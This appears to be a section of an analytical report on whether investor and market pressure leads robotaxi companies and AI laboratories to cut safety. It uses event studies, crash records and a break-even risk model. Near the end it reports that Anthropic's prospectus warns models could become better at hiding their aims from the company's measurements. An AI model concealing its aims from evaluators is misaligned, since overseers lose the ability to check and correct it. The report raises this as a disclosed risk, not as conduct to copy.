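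Tesla met its June deadline in Austin by launching with an employee in the passenger seat to watch the road and stop the car if necessary. The service was also small at first. A month after the launch, its cars had driven just over 7,000 miles there, according to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025). Launching on time with a human monitor is much less risky than doing so without one, so a company's launch date is a poor measure of how much safety it has given up.

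Removing the monitors was therefore the riskier decision, and Tesla made it in January 2026, three weeks after missing Musk's target. The timing is consistent with pressure to keep a promise to investors, but also with software that became ready slightly late. In its risk factors, Tesla told investors that it tested its products extensively but had, "like the rest of the industry", only a limited basis for judging their long-term reliability. It didn't give a standard that the cars had to meet before it removed the monitors.

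Expansion then sped up. Tesla launched in Dallas and Houston in April, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and the first Cybercabs began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. Su reports that by the end of September, Tesla's robotaxis had driven nearly two million miles without a human driver or monitor, roughly eight times the total three months earlier.

Tesla began its Cybercab service before its regulator had finished asking questions about the car. American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can challenge them afterwards. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab. Tesla asked for more time and got a 30-day extension to 30 October, eight weeks after the service began. Tesla also says that private buyers may get Cybercabs by the end of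 the year, though Dow (2026) points out in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that they won't be able to use them. Delivering the cars would still meet a public target.

### A pay award with a robotaxi target

In September 2025 Tesla's board granted Musk a performance award of 423.7 million shares, about 12 per cent of the company, divided into 12 equal parts. To earn each part, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to a set level, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and reach a growing number of operational milestones. According to the pay consultancy Meridian (2025), eight of the milestones are profit targets, and the other four are 20 million cars delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driver-assistance software, a million humanoid robots and a million robotaxis in commercial operation.

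Tesla has about 1,000 robotaxis, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a notice about a safety petition. To reach the target of one million by 2035, when the award's ten years end, Tesla would have to double its fleet roughly every eleven months. None of the award's 12 milestones measures safety.

Even so, the award gives Musk less reason to rush a launch than it first appears to. He needs any one milestone for the first part, any two for the second, and so on, so he could earn 11 of the 12 parts without reaching a million robotaxis. According to the trade publication R&D World, the board tests market value over six months as well as over 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price after a launch wouldn't be enough. Musk also has to wait seven and a half to ten years for the shares he earns. A serious crash that stopped the service for a year would cost him far more than a three-month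 delay.

The pay award rewards Tesla's chief executive for building a very large robotaxi business. Its targets of a million cars and an $8.5 trillion market value would seem much less plausible to someone who expected Tesla to share the market with five equal rivals. The award is therefore good evidence that his pay reflects ambitious expectations, but only weak evidence that those expectations make him launch too soon.

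Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with 77 per cent of the votes cast for or against it, according to Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). Musk could vote his own shares. None of the 14 proposals on the ballot concerned the safety of Tesla's self-driving cars. Critics objected to the award for other reasons. In a press article that Tesla filed with the securities regulator, New Mexico's state treasurer called it "unconscionable" because Musk was already the world's richest person and had, in her view, badly damaged the company. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, replied that Musk would get nothing unless he met the goals.

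In a risk factor about the award, Tesla warned investors only about commercial problems. It said the product goals could steer money towards things customers turned out not to want, but didn't mention that the goals might lead managers to deploy robotaxis before they were safe.

### Tesla's crash record

Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Four happened in driverless robotaxi service, at no more than about 5 mph, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno. The only two crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a human driver on board. The total of eight therefore makes the driverless service sound more dangerous than these reports show it to be.

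Small crash counts also vary a lot by chance. A fleet that averages four crashes every two months would have six or more in about a fifth of two-month periods, and two or fewer in about a quarter. A reliable comparison would need many more miles, and the mileage would have to come from the same cars and months as the crashes.

Tesla's Model Y robotaxis have crashed as well. In July 2026 Tesla sent NHTSA four more crash reports, and Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, notes that one was classed as a collision involving a remote operator. Even with no human monitor in the car, the system still involves people, and a remote operator steering by video can make mistakes. In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petitioner sent three video links, and the agency's notice lists no crashes or injuries.

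Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous blogger critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that Tesla's safety record is getting worse. The blogger finds that crashes rose faster than mileage both for the robotaxis and for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the software Tesla sells to private owners, who must supervise it. In the first nine months of 2026, there were 414 crashes off motorways in which airbags deployed, 186 per cent more than a year earlier, while FSD subscriptions grew by 67 per cent over a similar period. But FSD users were doing more of their driving in cities, where driving is harder, so a rising crash rate doesn't prove that the software got worse.

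Federal records also link Tesla's driver-assistance software to more serious crashes. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal crashes in which either FSD or Autopilot, an older Tesla system, was reported as engaged. That doesn't show that the software caused them. The cars also had drivers who were responsible for watching the road, which makes them a different product from the robotaxis. Tesla told investors that it generally insures itself against product liability claims, so it would usually have to pay any that arise from such crashes. With $45 billion in hand, it can't easily use limited liability to avoid paying, as a start-up might.

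### Waymo and its patient owner

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009, and Waymo offered fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo's parent company, now Alphabet, paid for everything for most of those eleven years. Alphabet reports Waymo's results combined with those of its other experimental companies. The group lost about $4.4 billion in 2024, or roughly 4 per cent of what Alphabet's businesses earned. Alphabet could have kept paying for years without anyone demanding a launch.

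Waymo's forecasts were also inaccurate, despite its patience. In 2018 it said it would add up to 20,000 electric Jaguars to its fleet in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. In September 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month* (Herger, 2026) discussed a figure equivalent to about 130,000 trips a day. Missing a forecast by years is evidently normal in this industry, whoever owns the company, so Tesla's missed dates don't show that investors pushed it into setting them.

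Outside investors first put money into Waymo in 2020. It raised $5.6 billion in 2024 and $16 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $126 billion, with Alphabet still the majority owner. Waymo has also expanded much faster. It served the public in five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025. By September 2026 it had reached 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas by Herger's count. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in late October Waymo was adding that coverage within a week.

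The new investors may not be why Waymo moved quickly. Waymo announced the Tampa service in November 2025, before the $16 billion round, so the money may have paid for an existing plan. Tesla's arrival or better technology could also explain the speed. Waymo still opens in stages. In early September it began giving rides to people who had signed up in San Diego and Tampa, and six weeks later it opened both services to everyone, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

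Waymo's safety record is good but includes some worrying faults. In May 2025 it recalled 1,212 cars because their software could let them hit gates and chains. That December it recalled more than 3,000 because they might drive past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had recorded about 20 such incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children got on and off buses, but Waymo refused. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph. Federal investigators looked into both the school bus incidents and the collision.

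The refusal in Austin is the most relevant of these events to the claim about investors, because Waymo had a rich parent company and could have afforded to lose a few hours' fares a day. It may have believed that its cars were still safer than the human drivers who would replace them, or that agreeing would encourage other cities to ask for limits. Even a company with a patient owner, then, can be reluctant to stop.

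### Aurora, Pony.ai, WeRide and TuSimple

Smaller companies have more reason to worry about losing investors' support, because they lose money and have no rich parent company to fund them. Aurora, which took over Uber's self-driving unit, told investors when it went public in 2021 that it would launch driverless trucks in late 2023. It postponed the launch more than once, including in October 2024, when it moved the date from the end of that year to April 2025 to finish checking the system. The trucks began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston that spring, after four years of supervised trips covering three million miles. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back behind the wheel at the truck maker's request, though Aurora said the truck didn't need one. The company had enough money to delay the launch because shareholders bought over $1.2 billion of new shares in 2023 and 2024.

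Two Chinese companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, sold shares in New York in late 2024. Pony.ai told investors it would have 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025, and it passed the target. It had run a public service with safety operators since 2018 and had begun to remove them by 2023, before it had public shareholders. Its worst-documented safety problem also came before the share sale. California suspended its driverless testing permit in 2021 after one of its cars hit a road divider, and later revoked its remaining permit because of its safety drivers' poor driving records. WeRide started carrying passengers with operators on board in 2019 and opened a commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi in late 2025. Chinese authorities publish much less about crashes than NHTSA does, which makes both companies hard to compare with Waymo or Tesla.

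TuSimple, an American trucking company with operations in China, best fits the claim that investor expectations push developers to cut safety corners. It raised over $1 billion from the public in April 2021 and promised to run a truck with nobody on board by the end of the year. It did so on 22 December, during an 80-mile night trip in Arizona. In April 2022, another of its trucks, with people on board, swerved into a concrete barrier on a motorway because the software had carried out an outdated command. TuSimple blamed human error. Journalists later reported that former employees thought the company had put speed ahead of safety.

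Shareholders then sued TuSimple, alleging that it had misled them about safety and about its links to another company. TuSimple agreed in 2024 to settle for $189 million. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but it shows that securities law can make false reassurance about safety expensive. Because shareholders sue to recover their own losses, the threat of a suit discourages misleading statements more than it discourages dangerous driving.

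### Comparing the companies

| Company | Owners and need for money | Public deadlines | Testing before driverless service | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Listed; large cash reserves | Many, mostly missed | Seven months of monitored rides, plus billions of miles by supervised private cars | Mostly slow driverless Cybercab crashes; questions from NHTSA |
| Waymo | Alphabet, with outside investors since 2020 | Few; missed its 2018 targets | Eleven years, including about 20 million miles on public roads | Far fewer injuries than human drivers; several recalls |
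| Aurora | Listed; loses money | Late 2023, missed by over a year | Four years of supervised deliveries | Observer returned to the cab after launch |
| Pony.ai | Private until 2024; loses money | 1,000 cars by the end of 2025, met | About five years with operators | Lost its California permits; few Chinese data |
| WeRide | Private until 2024; loses money | Fleet targets | Several years with operators | Few public data |
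| TuSimple | Listed in 2021; lost money | One driverless trip by the end of 2021, met | About six years from its founding to the trip | Crash in 2022; never opened a regular driverless service |

These cases show a faint link between financial pressure and weaker safety. The company with the most patient owner tested for longest and has published the best safety record, while TuSimple met a deadline soon after selling shares, and one of its trucks crashed a few months later. But Aurora needed investors' money at least as badly as TuSimple and still postponed its launch, and Cruise had the crash in San Francisco despite having a rich owner, General Motors.

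Even a much clearer pattern among so few companies would be weak evidence. Suppose four of eight companies are under strong pressure from investors, and four of the eight have a serious crash. If pressure made no difference, at least three of the four companies that crashed would be under pressure 24 per cent of the time by chance. The companies also differ in ways that could matter more than funding. Some operate trucks and others taxis, they work under different regulators, and Tesla relies on cameras while Waymo also uses laser sensors. A convincing study would need dozens of companies.

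### Whether delay costs lives

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested the argument that delaying robotaxis leads to more deaths. They compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were nearly perfect. Allowing them early usually saved more lives, and could save hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The result depends on the cars becoming common and continuing to improve after release.

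Waymo provides the best evidence that the first condition, greater safety, can be met. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The company's later figures, covering 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90 per cent fewer serious crashes. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

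Waymo had an interest in these results, but modest errors in the comparison could not explain such large differences. There is much less evidence about deaths. The US has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in only one or two deaths over the 127 million miles. It is plausible that Waymo's cars reduce deaths as much as injuries, but they have not driven far enough to establish this.

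The argument also justifies less haste than it seems to. A hypothetical new fleet that drove 100 million miles a year and prevented 80 per cent of the deaths that human drivers would cause over that distance would save about one life a year. Delaying it for three months would therefore lead to about 0.25 more deaths on average. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would kill three people before the company noticed, three months of testing that reliably found it would prevent an average of 0.3 deaths. Testing would be slightly better than launching immediately, even though the cars were already much safer than human drivers. With a fleet ten times as large and the same fault, the delay would lead to far more deaths than it prevented.

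Each company must also show that its own cars are safe. Waymo's record can't show whether Tesla was right to remove its safety monitors in January 2026, because the two companies use different sensors and software. The number of lives an early launch could save also depends on how passengers would otherwise travel. In a city where Waymo already has spare cars, a rival that launches three months early mostly takes passengers who would have ridden safely with Waymo. The rival still gains market share, which may be what its investors are paying for.

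## How markets price safety incidents and delays

If investors care mainly about who wins the market, a self-driving company's shares should fall further after a delay than after one of its cars kills someone. Comparing the two drops requires separating each event's effect from everything else that moved the share price that day.

### How an event study works

Economists do this with an event study. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, gives the standard account of the method, which assumes that investors react quickly to news. The researcher first takes a period before the event, often about 120 trading days, and estimates how the share normally moves with the market:

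normal return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share's return responds to the market's, and α is any steady drift in the share's return that is separate from the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns for the days around the event.

Tesla's presentation of the Cybercab on the evening of 10 October 2024 shows how this works. Tesla's shares had closed at $238.77 that afternoon, according to Interactive Brokers (2024). The next day they fell 8.8 per cent to $217.80, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 0.6 per cent. Suppose that Tesla normally moved twice as much as the market and otherwise had no tendency to rise or fall. It should then have risen 1.2 per cent, so its abnormal return was −10 per cent. On the next trading day Tesla rose 0.6 per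 cent and the market 0.8 per cent, an abnormal return of −1 per cent. The cumulative abnormal return was about −11 per cent, or $84 billion for a company then worth $763 billion.

Tesla's shares fell 7 per cent after its robotaxi event, although nobody had been hurt. According to Fortune's *Elon Musk's robotaxi event proves a flop, driving Tesla shares down 7%* (2024), one group of analysts had expected more because Waymo was already providing 100,000 rides a week, and many complained that Tesla gave no data on its software's progress. Uber's shares rose by almost 11 per cent the same day, apparently because investors thought a weaker Tesla left more of the market to others.

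A single event has to move a company's share price a lot to stand out from ordinary fluctuations. If Tesla's daily abnormal return is typically about 3 per cent in either direction, a movement needs to reach about 6 per cent before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At Tesla's value in October 2026, that is roughly $87 billion, so a crash could cost shareholders $20 billion without the loss being detectable in one day's price.

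Looking at more days doesn't solve the problem, because more unrelated news arrives. Two weeks after the Cybercab presentation, Tesla's shares rose 22 per cent in a day on good quarterly results. The choice of comparison index can also distort the result. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) considers bad news about the chip maker Intel that raises the shares of its rival AMD. The news also raises an industry index that includes AMD, so comparing Intel with that index exaggerates Intel's loss. An index of robotaxi companies that included Uber would have exaggerated Tesla's loss in the same way.

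### Research on car recalls

Carmakers announce so many recalls that researchers can average the stock-price reactions, which cancels out most of the effect of unrelated news. *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (Jarrell and Peltzman, 1985) studied 63 major recalls by American carmakers. The average abnormal return over the eleven days around each announcement was −2.48 per cent, a loss greater than the direct cost of the recalls, and rivals' shareholders lost money too. Jarrell and Peltzman concluded that such losses were enough to deter companies from selling dangerous cars.

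Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the same recalls and disagreed. Some recalls happened so close together that the effect of one could be counted as part of another's. After they removed the overlaps and corrected some classifications, 29 recalls remained. The average loss fell to 0.31 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero, and only one recall clearly moved the company's share price.

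Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, studied 91 recalls that the *Wall Street Journal* hadn't hinted at in advance. Shares fell by 0.64 per cent over two days, but gained 1.11 per cent on the sixth and seventh trading days after the announcement. The initial fall was clearly different from zero only in 1977 and 1978, when the federal regulator was enforcing the recall law vigorously. Shares rose after about 40 per cent of the recalls, so a manager watching them one at a time would have learned little. On 64 per cent of the announcement days, the newspaper also carried other stories about the same company.

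Bromiley and Marcus then asked whether a loss of this size would have deterred Ford from selling the Pinto, a small car of the 1970s with a dangerous fuel tank. Ford had developed it in 38 months instead of the usual 43. They estimated the gains and losses from selling 1.5 million of the cars, in 1981 dollars:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by not fixing the tank | $16.5 million | $34.5 million |
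| Gained by launching early | $12.4 million | $20.1 million |
| Legal costs | −$23.6 million | −$33.6 million |
| Net gain before any recall | $5.3 million | $21.0 million |

Ford's 210.6 million shares were worth about $20 each, or $4.2 billion in total, so a 0.64 per cent fall in the share price would have cost shareholders $27 million. For managers who cared only about that loss, selling the defective car was profitable unless the chance of a recall was above 20 per cent on the low estimate, or nearly 80 per cent on the high one. With the larger share-price falls of 1977 and 1978, those thresholds drop to 9 and 34 per cent, and the stock market deterred carmakers most when the regulator was already deterring them.

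Later research mostly finds small reactions. *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices* (Stephan, 2018), an undergraduate thesis, examined 201 recalls of more than 250,000 vehicles each between 1980 and 2016. The average effect was close to zero over every period tested, in both recessions and good years. *Impact of Product Recalls on Stock Price and the Role of Brand Concepts* (Guo, 2023), a master's essay, covered 1,165 recalls between 2000 and 2021. The average abnormal return over seven days was −0.15 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Returns were about 0.6 percentage points lower after recalls for faults that could cause a crash, fire or injury than after other recalls, but the evidence for this difference was weak, and the difference faded when Guo followed the shares for longer.

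Other studies do find a penalty. *Product Recalls and Security Prices* examined 1,460 American recalls from several industries between 1990 and 2014 and found clear share-price losses when recalls were announced, while rivals gained briefly. The rivals' gains fit a contest for customers better than Jarrell and Peltzman's finding that rivals also lose. Gao, Xie and colleagues found that the loss depended on how dangerous the fault was, how new the product was and how much the company had advertised beforehand. The Marketing Science Institute's summary, *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, reports that across 280 recalls, companies did best in the long run if they acted voluntarily and put things right.

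An average near zero can hide a rare disaster. Guo notes that Toyota's shares fell 22 per cent in the two weeks after its huge recall in 2010 over floor mats that could trap the accelerator. Investors may also have already allowed for ordinary recalls. If they expect four a year at $50 million each, the share price reflects $200 million a year of recall costs before any announcement, so the fourth recall should barely change it. A company that became more careless would still lose value once investors learned to expect six. Similarly, if investors thought a particular recall had a 50 per cent chance of happening, its announcement lowers the company's value by only half the recall's cost.

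### Few studies of AI incidents

Peer-reviewed event studies of AI incidents are rare, and studies of robotaxi crashes are even rarer. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms* (2024) covers five American companies and finds an average abnormal return of −21.04 per cent. Other financial companies lost only 0.13 per cent over three days. With five companies, one extreme case can dominate the average. For example, a fall of 80 per cent at one company and about 6 per cent at each of the other four would give roughly the same figure.

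Share-price evidence is scarce partly because some developers had no publicly traded shares of their own. Uber was private when its test car killed Elaine Herzberg, and GM owned most of Cruise. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public share price during most of their known incidents. Sometimes only a supplier was publicly traded. The Fly's *Nvidia declines after self-driving Uber car kills pedestrian* (2018) reported that shares in Nvidia, which Uber had chosen to supply computers for its cars, fell the day after Herzberg's death. But Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal was also pulling down technology shares that day.

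### Tesla's crashes and its robotaxi launch

Tesla has the longest record of any listed company in the field. The returns below are not adjusted for movements in the S&P 500, which represents the market.

| Date | News about Tesla | Tesla | Market | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2016 | First known death with Autopilot on, made public the evening before | +2.0% | +0.2% | Recovery from the shock of Britain's vote to leave the EU |
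| 27 March 2018 | Federal investigation of a fatal Model X crash | −8.2% | −1.7% | Technology shares fell; Nvidia suspended self-driving tests |
| 16–17 August 2021 | Federal investigation of Autopilot crashes at emergency scenes | −7.2% | −0.4% | Weak economic figures from China and the US |
| 20 May 2022 | Federal investigation of a crash that killed three people | −6.4% | 0.0% | Harassment allegation against Musk; recent removal from a sustainability index |
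| 13 December 2023 | Recall of two million cars over Autopilot | +1.0% | +1.4% | US central bank signalled lower interest rates |
| 23 June 2025 | First trading day after the Austin robotaxi launch | +8.2% | +1.0% | Fears of a wider war with Iran eased |

Tesla's shares first dipped on the news of the 2016 death. *What Tesla's Fatal Crash Means for the Path to Driverless Cars* (Morris, 2016) described the losses as modest and suggested that investors blamed two human drivers more than the software. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2016) saw more "headline risk" than real risk to the company. Tesla and Musk sold more than $2 billion of shares eleven days after the crash, about six weeks before the public learned of it, so the buyers couldn't have demanded a lower price to account for the crash. Tesla later explained that it hadn't finished its own investigation at the time of the sale.

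Tesla's shares fell briefly after a fatal Model X crash in 2018, and the fall coincided with bad financial news. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Stock Crashes After Model X Fatality & Fire* attributed a drop of nearly 5 per cent to the investigation of the crash, and the shares fell further before the close. They dropped almost 8 per cent more the next day, but by then the rating agency Moody's had downgraded Tesla's debt because of slow Model 3 production and a shortage of cash. By 5 April, after better production figures, the shares were above their price before the investigation, even though Tesla had confirmed on 30 March that Autopilot was on during the crash.

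Analysts reacted calmly in 2021 as well. In *Tesla Shares Crash as NHTSA Opens Autopilot Investigation*, Morningstar kept its estimate of Tesla's value at $570 a share because it expected the investigation to end with a software update and some extra warnings. The share price fell from $717.28 to $649.48 and recovered to about $690 the next day, according to a post on TradingView. Notebookcheck reported that the 2022 crash investigation came alongside the allegation against Musk and Tesla's removal from the index, so nobody can say how much of the 2022 fall was due to the crash.

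Tesla's shares lost nearly all their gain from the robotaxi launch within a week. They rose from $322.16 to $348.68 on the first day but ended the week at $323.63, while the market rose 3.4 per cent. If Tesla normally moves twice as much as the market, its abnormal return for the week was about −6 per cent. Passengers had posted videos of the cars making mistakes, and the federal safety regulator asked Tesla about them. Tesla's European sales figures were also poor that week, and a senior executive left. It isn't clear whether the driving mistakes or the poor sales erased the gain.

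The Cybercab's low-speed crashes in 2026 are even harder to assess, because any plausible loss from them is far below $87 billion, the smallest drop in Tesla's market value that would stand out from its normal movements.

### Cruise, TuSimple and Waymo

Cruise suffered a much larger loss. After its October 2023 crash and the suspension of its permits, it cut the price it used for employees' shares by 51 per cent, from $24.27 to $11.80. These were not stock market prices, but Cruise had a reason to keep them high because they affected its employees' wealth.

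GM's own share price is harder to interpret. The shares fell by about 2 per cent on 24 October 2023, when California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. That day GM also withdrew its profit forecast because of a strike, and the union extended the strike to one of GM's most profitable factories. Five weeks later GM announced that it would spend much less on Cruise and buy back $10 billion of its shares. The shares rose by more than 9 per cent, probably mostly because of the buyback. When GM stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, its shares rose by around 3 per cent in after-hours trading.

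These gains count against the claim that investors always want speed. By 2024, many of GM's shareholders seem to have thought that Cruise would cost more than it would ever earn, so if they pressured GM, it was to stop competing.

TuSimple's shares also fell less on news of a crash than on other news. They fell by around 10 per cent in August 2022, when the *Wall Street Journal* described the company's truck crash that April. By then they had already lost about three quarters of their value since the company went public in 2021. On 31 October 2022 the board dismissed the chief executive, and the shares lost nearly half their remaining value in a day. Journalists had just reported federal investigations into TuSimple's links with a Chinese-backed company, and investors had reason to doubt what managers told them. The crash may have contributed to that doubt, but the October fall can't be treated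 as a measure of what the accident cost shareholders.

Delays can lower a company's valuation even without an accident, as happened with Waymo. Morgan Stanley valued the company at $175 billion in 2018, but cut its estimate by 40 per cent, to $105 billion, in September 2019 because Waymo was taking longer than expected to remove its safety drivers and expand. In 2020, outside investors bought shares at a price that implied a value of about $30 billion. Waymo's valuation rose to more than $45 billion in 2024 and $126 billion in February 2026, after it had expanded its driverless service.

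Safety problems seem to have made much less difference. Waymo recalled its software in February 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed truck. CMC Markets' *What Lies Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Stocks After Waymo's Recall?* listed the recall among several problems that had weighed on funds investing in self-driving companies. The $126 billion valuation came within weeks of the Santa Monica collision with a child, while federal investigators were looking into Waymo's behaviour around school buses. The new investors may have agreed most of the terms before the collision, so the valuation is only weak evidence that they considered it unimportant.

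Alphabet's share price is not conclusive evidence of how investors price safety incidents or delays at Waymo. Alphabet was worth around $4 trillion in early 2026, so losing Waymo entirely would have reduced its value by only about 3 per cent.

### Alphabet and the Bard error

On 8 February 2023, journalists noticed that an advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell from $107.64 to $99.37, or 7.7 per cent, while the market fell 1.1 per cent. If Alphabet normally moved slightly more than the market, the abnormal return was about −6.5 per cent, equivalent to some $90 billion in market value.

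The error harmed nobody. It came a day after Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology, and on the same morning as a Google presentation that many investors thought lacked substance. The loss could therefore have been a penalty for showing a product too early, which would encourage Google to test more, or for being behind Microsoft, which would encourage it to hurry. Google opened Bard to the public six weeks later, and by early April its shares had regained their earlier price.

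### Accidents compared with delays

The closest example of a pure delay came on 11 July 2024, when Tesla was reported to have postponed its Cybercab presentation from August to October so that engineers could build more prototypes. Tesla's shares fell 8.4 per cent and the market fell 0.9 per cent. Assuming that Tesla moves twice as much as the market, the abnormal return was −6.6 per cent. The same calculation gives −4.8 per cent for the announcement of the 2018 investigation into a fatal crash, so the two-month delay to a presentation apparently caused the larger loss.

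Both figures are uncertain. Technology shares were falling in July 2024, and Tesla's had just risen for eleven straight days. Investors also learn from a delay that the product is less advanced than they thought, and they would have marked the shares down for that even if they didn't care who came first. Postponing a finished product for another month of tests might lower the share price less. Tesla has also missed many robotaxi dates without a comparable fall, perhaps because few investors still believed them.

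If a delay really cost a company 6.6 per cent of its value and an accident 4.8 per cent, managers who cared only about the share price would choose a certain accident over a delay. If an accident instead cost 51 per cent, as at Cruise, they would accept at most about a 13 per cent chance of one to avoid the same delay. Their choice therefore depends heavily on the accident penalty, which is about ten times larger in the second case.

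### How much risk a larger prize justifies

Suppose launching early adds 5 percentage points to a company's chance of winning a $100 billion market, which makes the early launch worth $5 billion. If an accident would cost the company $10 billion, launching early pays as long as it adds less than 50 percentage points to the risk of an accident. If the market is worth only $20 billion, the early launch is worth $1 billion, and the company will accept at most 10 points of extra risk. In this example, investors who believe in a bigger market make the company more reckless.

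Suppose instead that an accident reduces the company's chance of winning by 50 percentage points. In the $100 billion market, an accident then costs $50 billion, and the break-even risk is the $5 billion gain from hurrying divided by that loss, or 10 per cent. In the $20 billion market, it is $1 billion divided by $10 billion, also 10 per cent. The size of the prize makes no difference because it increases the gain from hurrying and the loss from an accident in the same proportion.

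Most real accidents would do some of both. If *V* is the value of the market, *g* the chance of winning that an early launch adds, *C* the fixed cost of an accident and *f* the chance of winning that an accident destroys, the break-even risk is *gV*/(*C* + *fV*). With the same figures as before, this gives:

| | $20 billion market | $100 billion market | $500 billion market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident costs $10 billion | 10% | 50% | Any risk |
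| Accident removes half the chance of winning | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accident does both | 5% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

When an accident does both, a larger prize still makes the company accept more risk, but never a risk above 10 per cent. That ceiling is *g*/*f*, the chance gained by hurrying divided by the chance lost in an accident. Investors can still raise the ceiling by convincing managers that being first matters more. If managers believe that an early launch adds 10 points instead of 5, the ceiling doubles to 20 per cent. But they might also conclude that a company forced off the road for a year could never catch up, which would increase *f* and lower the ceiling again.

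The Ford Pinto case and Tesla's driver-assistance crashes fit the fixed-cost version best. Both companies could keep selling cars after an accident, and Tesla's shares recovered from the 2018 fall within two weeks. Alphabet's chatbot error also cost it money without removing it from the market. Drug development is closer to the opposite extreme, because a dangerous side effect can end a product. *The reaction of sponsor stock prices to clinical trial outcomes* found that the worst abnormal return after a safety failure in a trial was −80 per cent.

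Cruise fits the second version. It needed California's permission to operate in its most important city, and Waymo was already carrying passengers there when the state suspended Cruise. Uber falls in between, since it spent nine months off the road but still raised $1 billion for its self-driving unit the following year. Recalls and collisions have so far done Waymo only modest harm. But it depends on permits as Cruise did, and could lose far more after a serious crash.

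Cruise had more to lose from an accident than almost any other company, yet it expanded quickly. Its managers may have thought an accident was unlikely, since they were telling the public that their cars drove better than people. If expanding is profitable whenever the risk of an accident is below 10 per cent, managers who believe the risk is 1 per cent have no financial reason to hold back.

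## What AI laboratories' funding, filings and releases show

Most AI laboratories were private until recently, so outsiders had to judge them by interviews and leaks. Two of them went public in 2026. Elon Musk's xAI merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and SpaceX listed in June. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and listed in November. OpenAI ruled out a listing that year.

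### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 335-page prospectus contains 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk factors at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Facebook's owner Meta used when it listed. Length alone means little, because companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before they list, as Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

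Some of the warnings are unusual, though. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company also warned that its models might improve too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that it might become worse at measuring whether they behave as intended because they have become better at hiding their aims.

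Anthropic gave a commercial reason for moving fast anyway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, reports that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Korinek and Vipra thought this research feedback loop could produce a lasting leader, and Anthropic evidently expects something similar.

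A week later, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that using AI to speed up research could make its models improve faster than it could develop and test safeguards for them. It added that it had failed in the past to notice promptly when its research sped up, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic considers this use of AI necessary to keep up with rivals, but also expects it to strain its safety work. No other document from a leading laboratory comes as close to describing a race that weakens safety. Anthropic gives its rivals as the reason for hurrying, and nothing in the warning suggests that investors asked it to.

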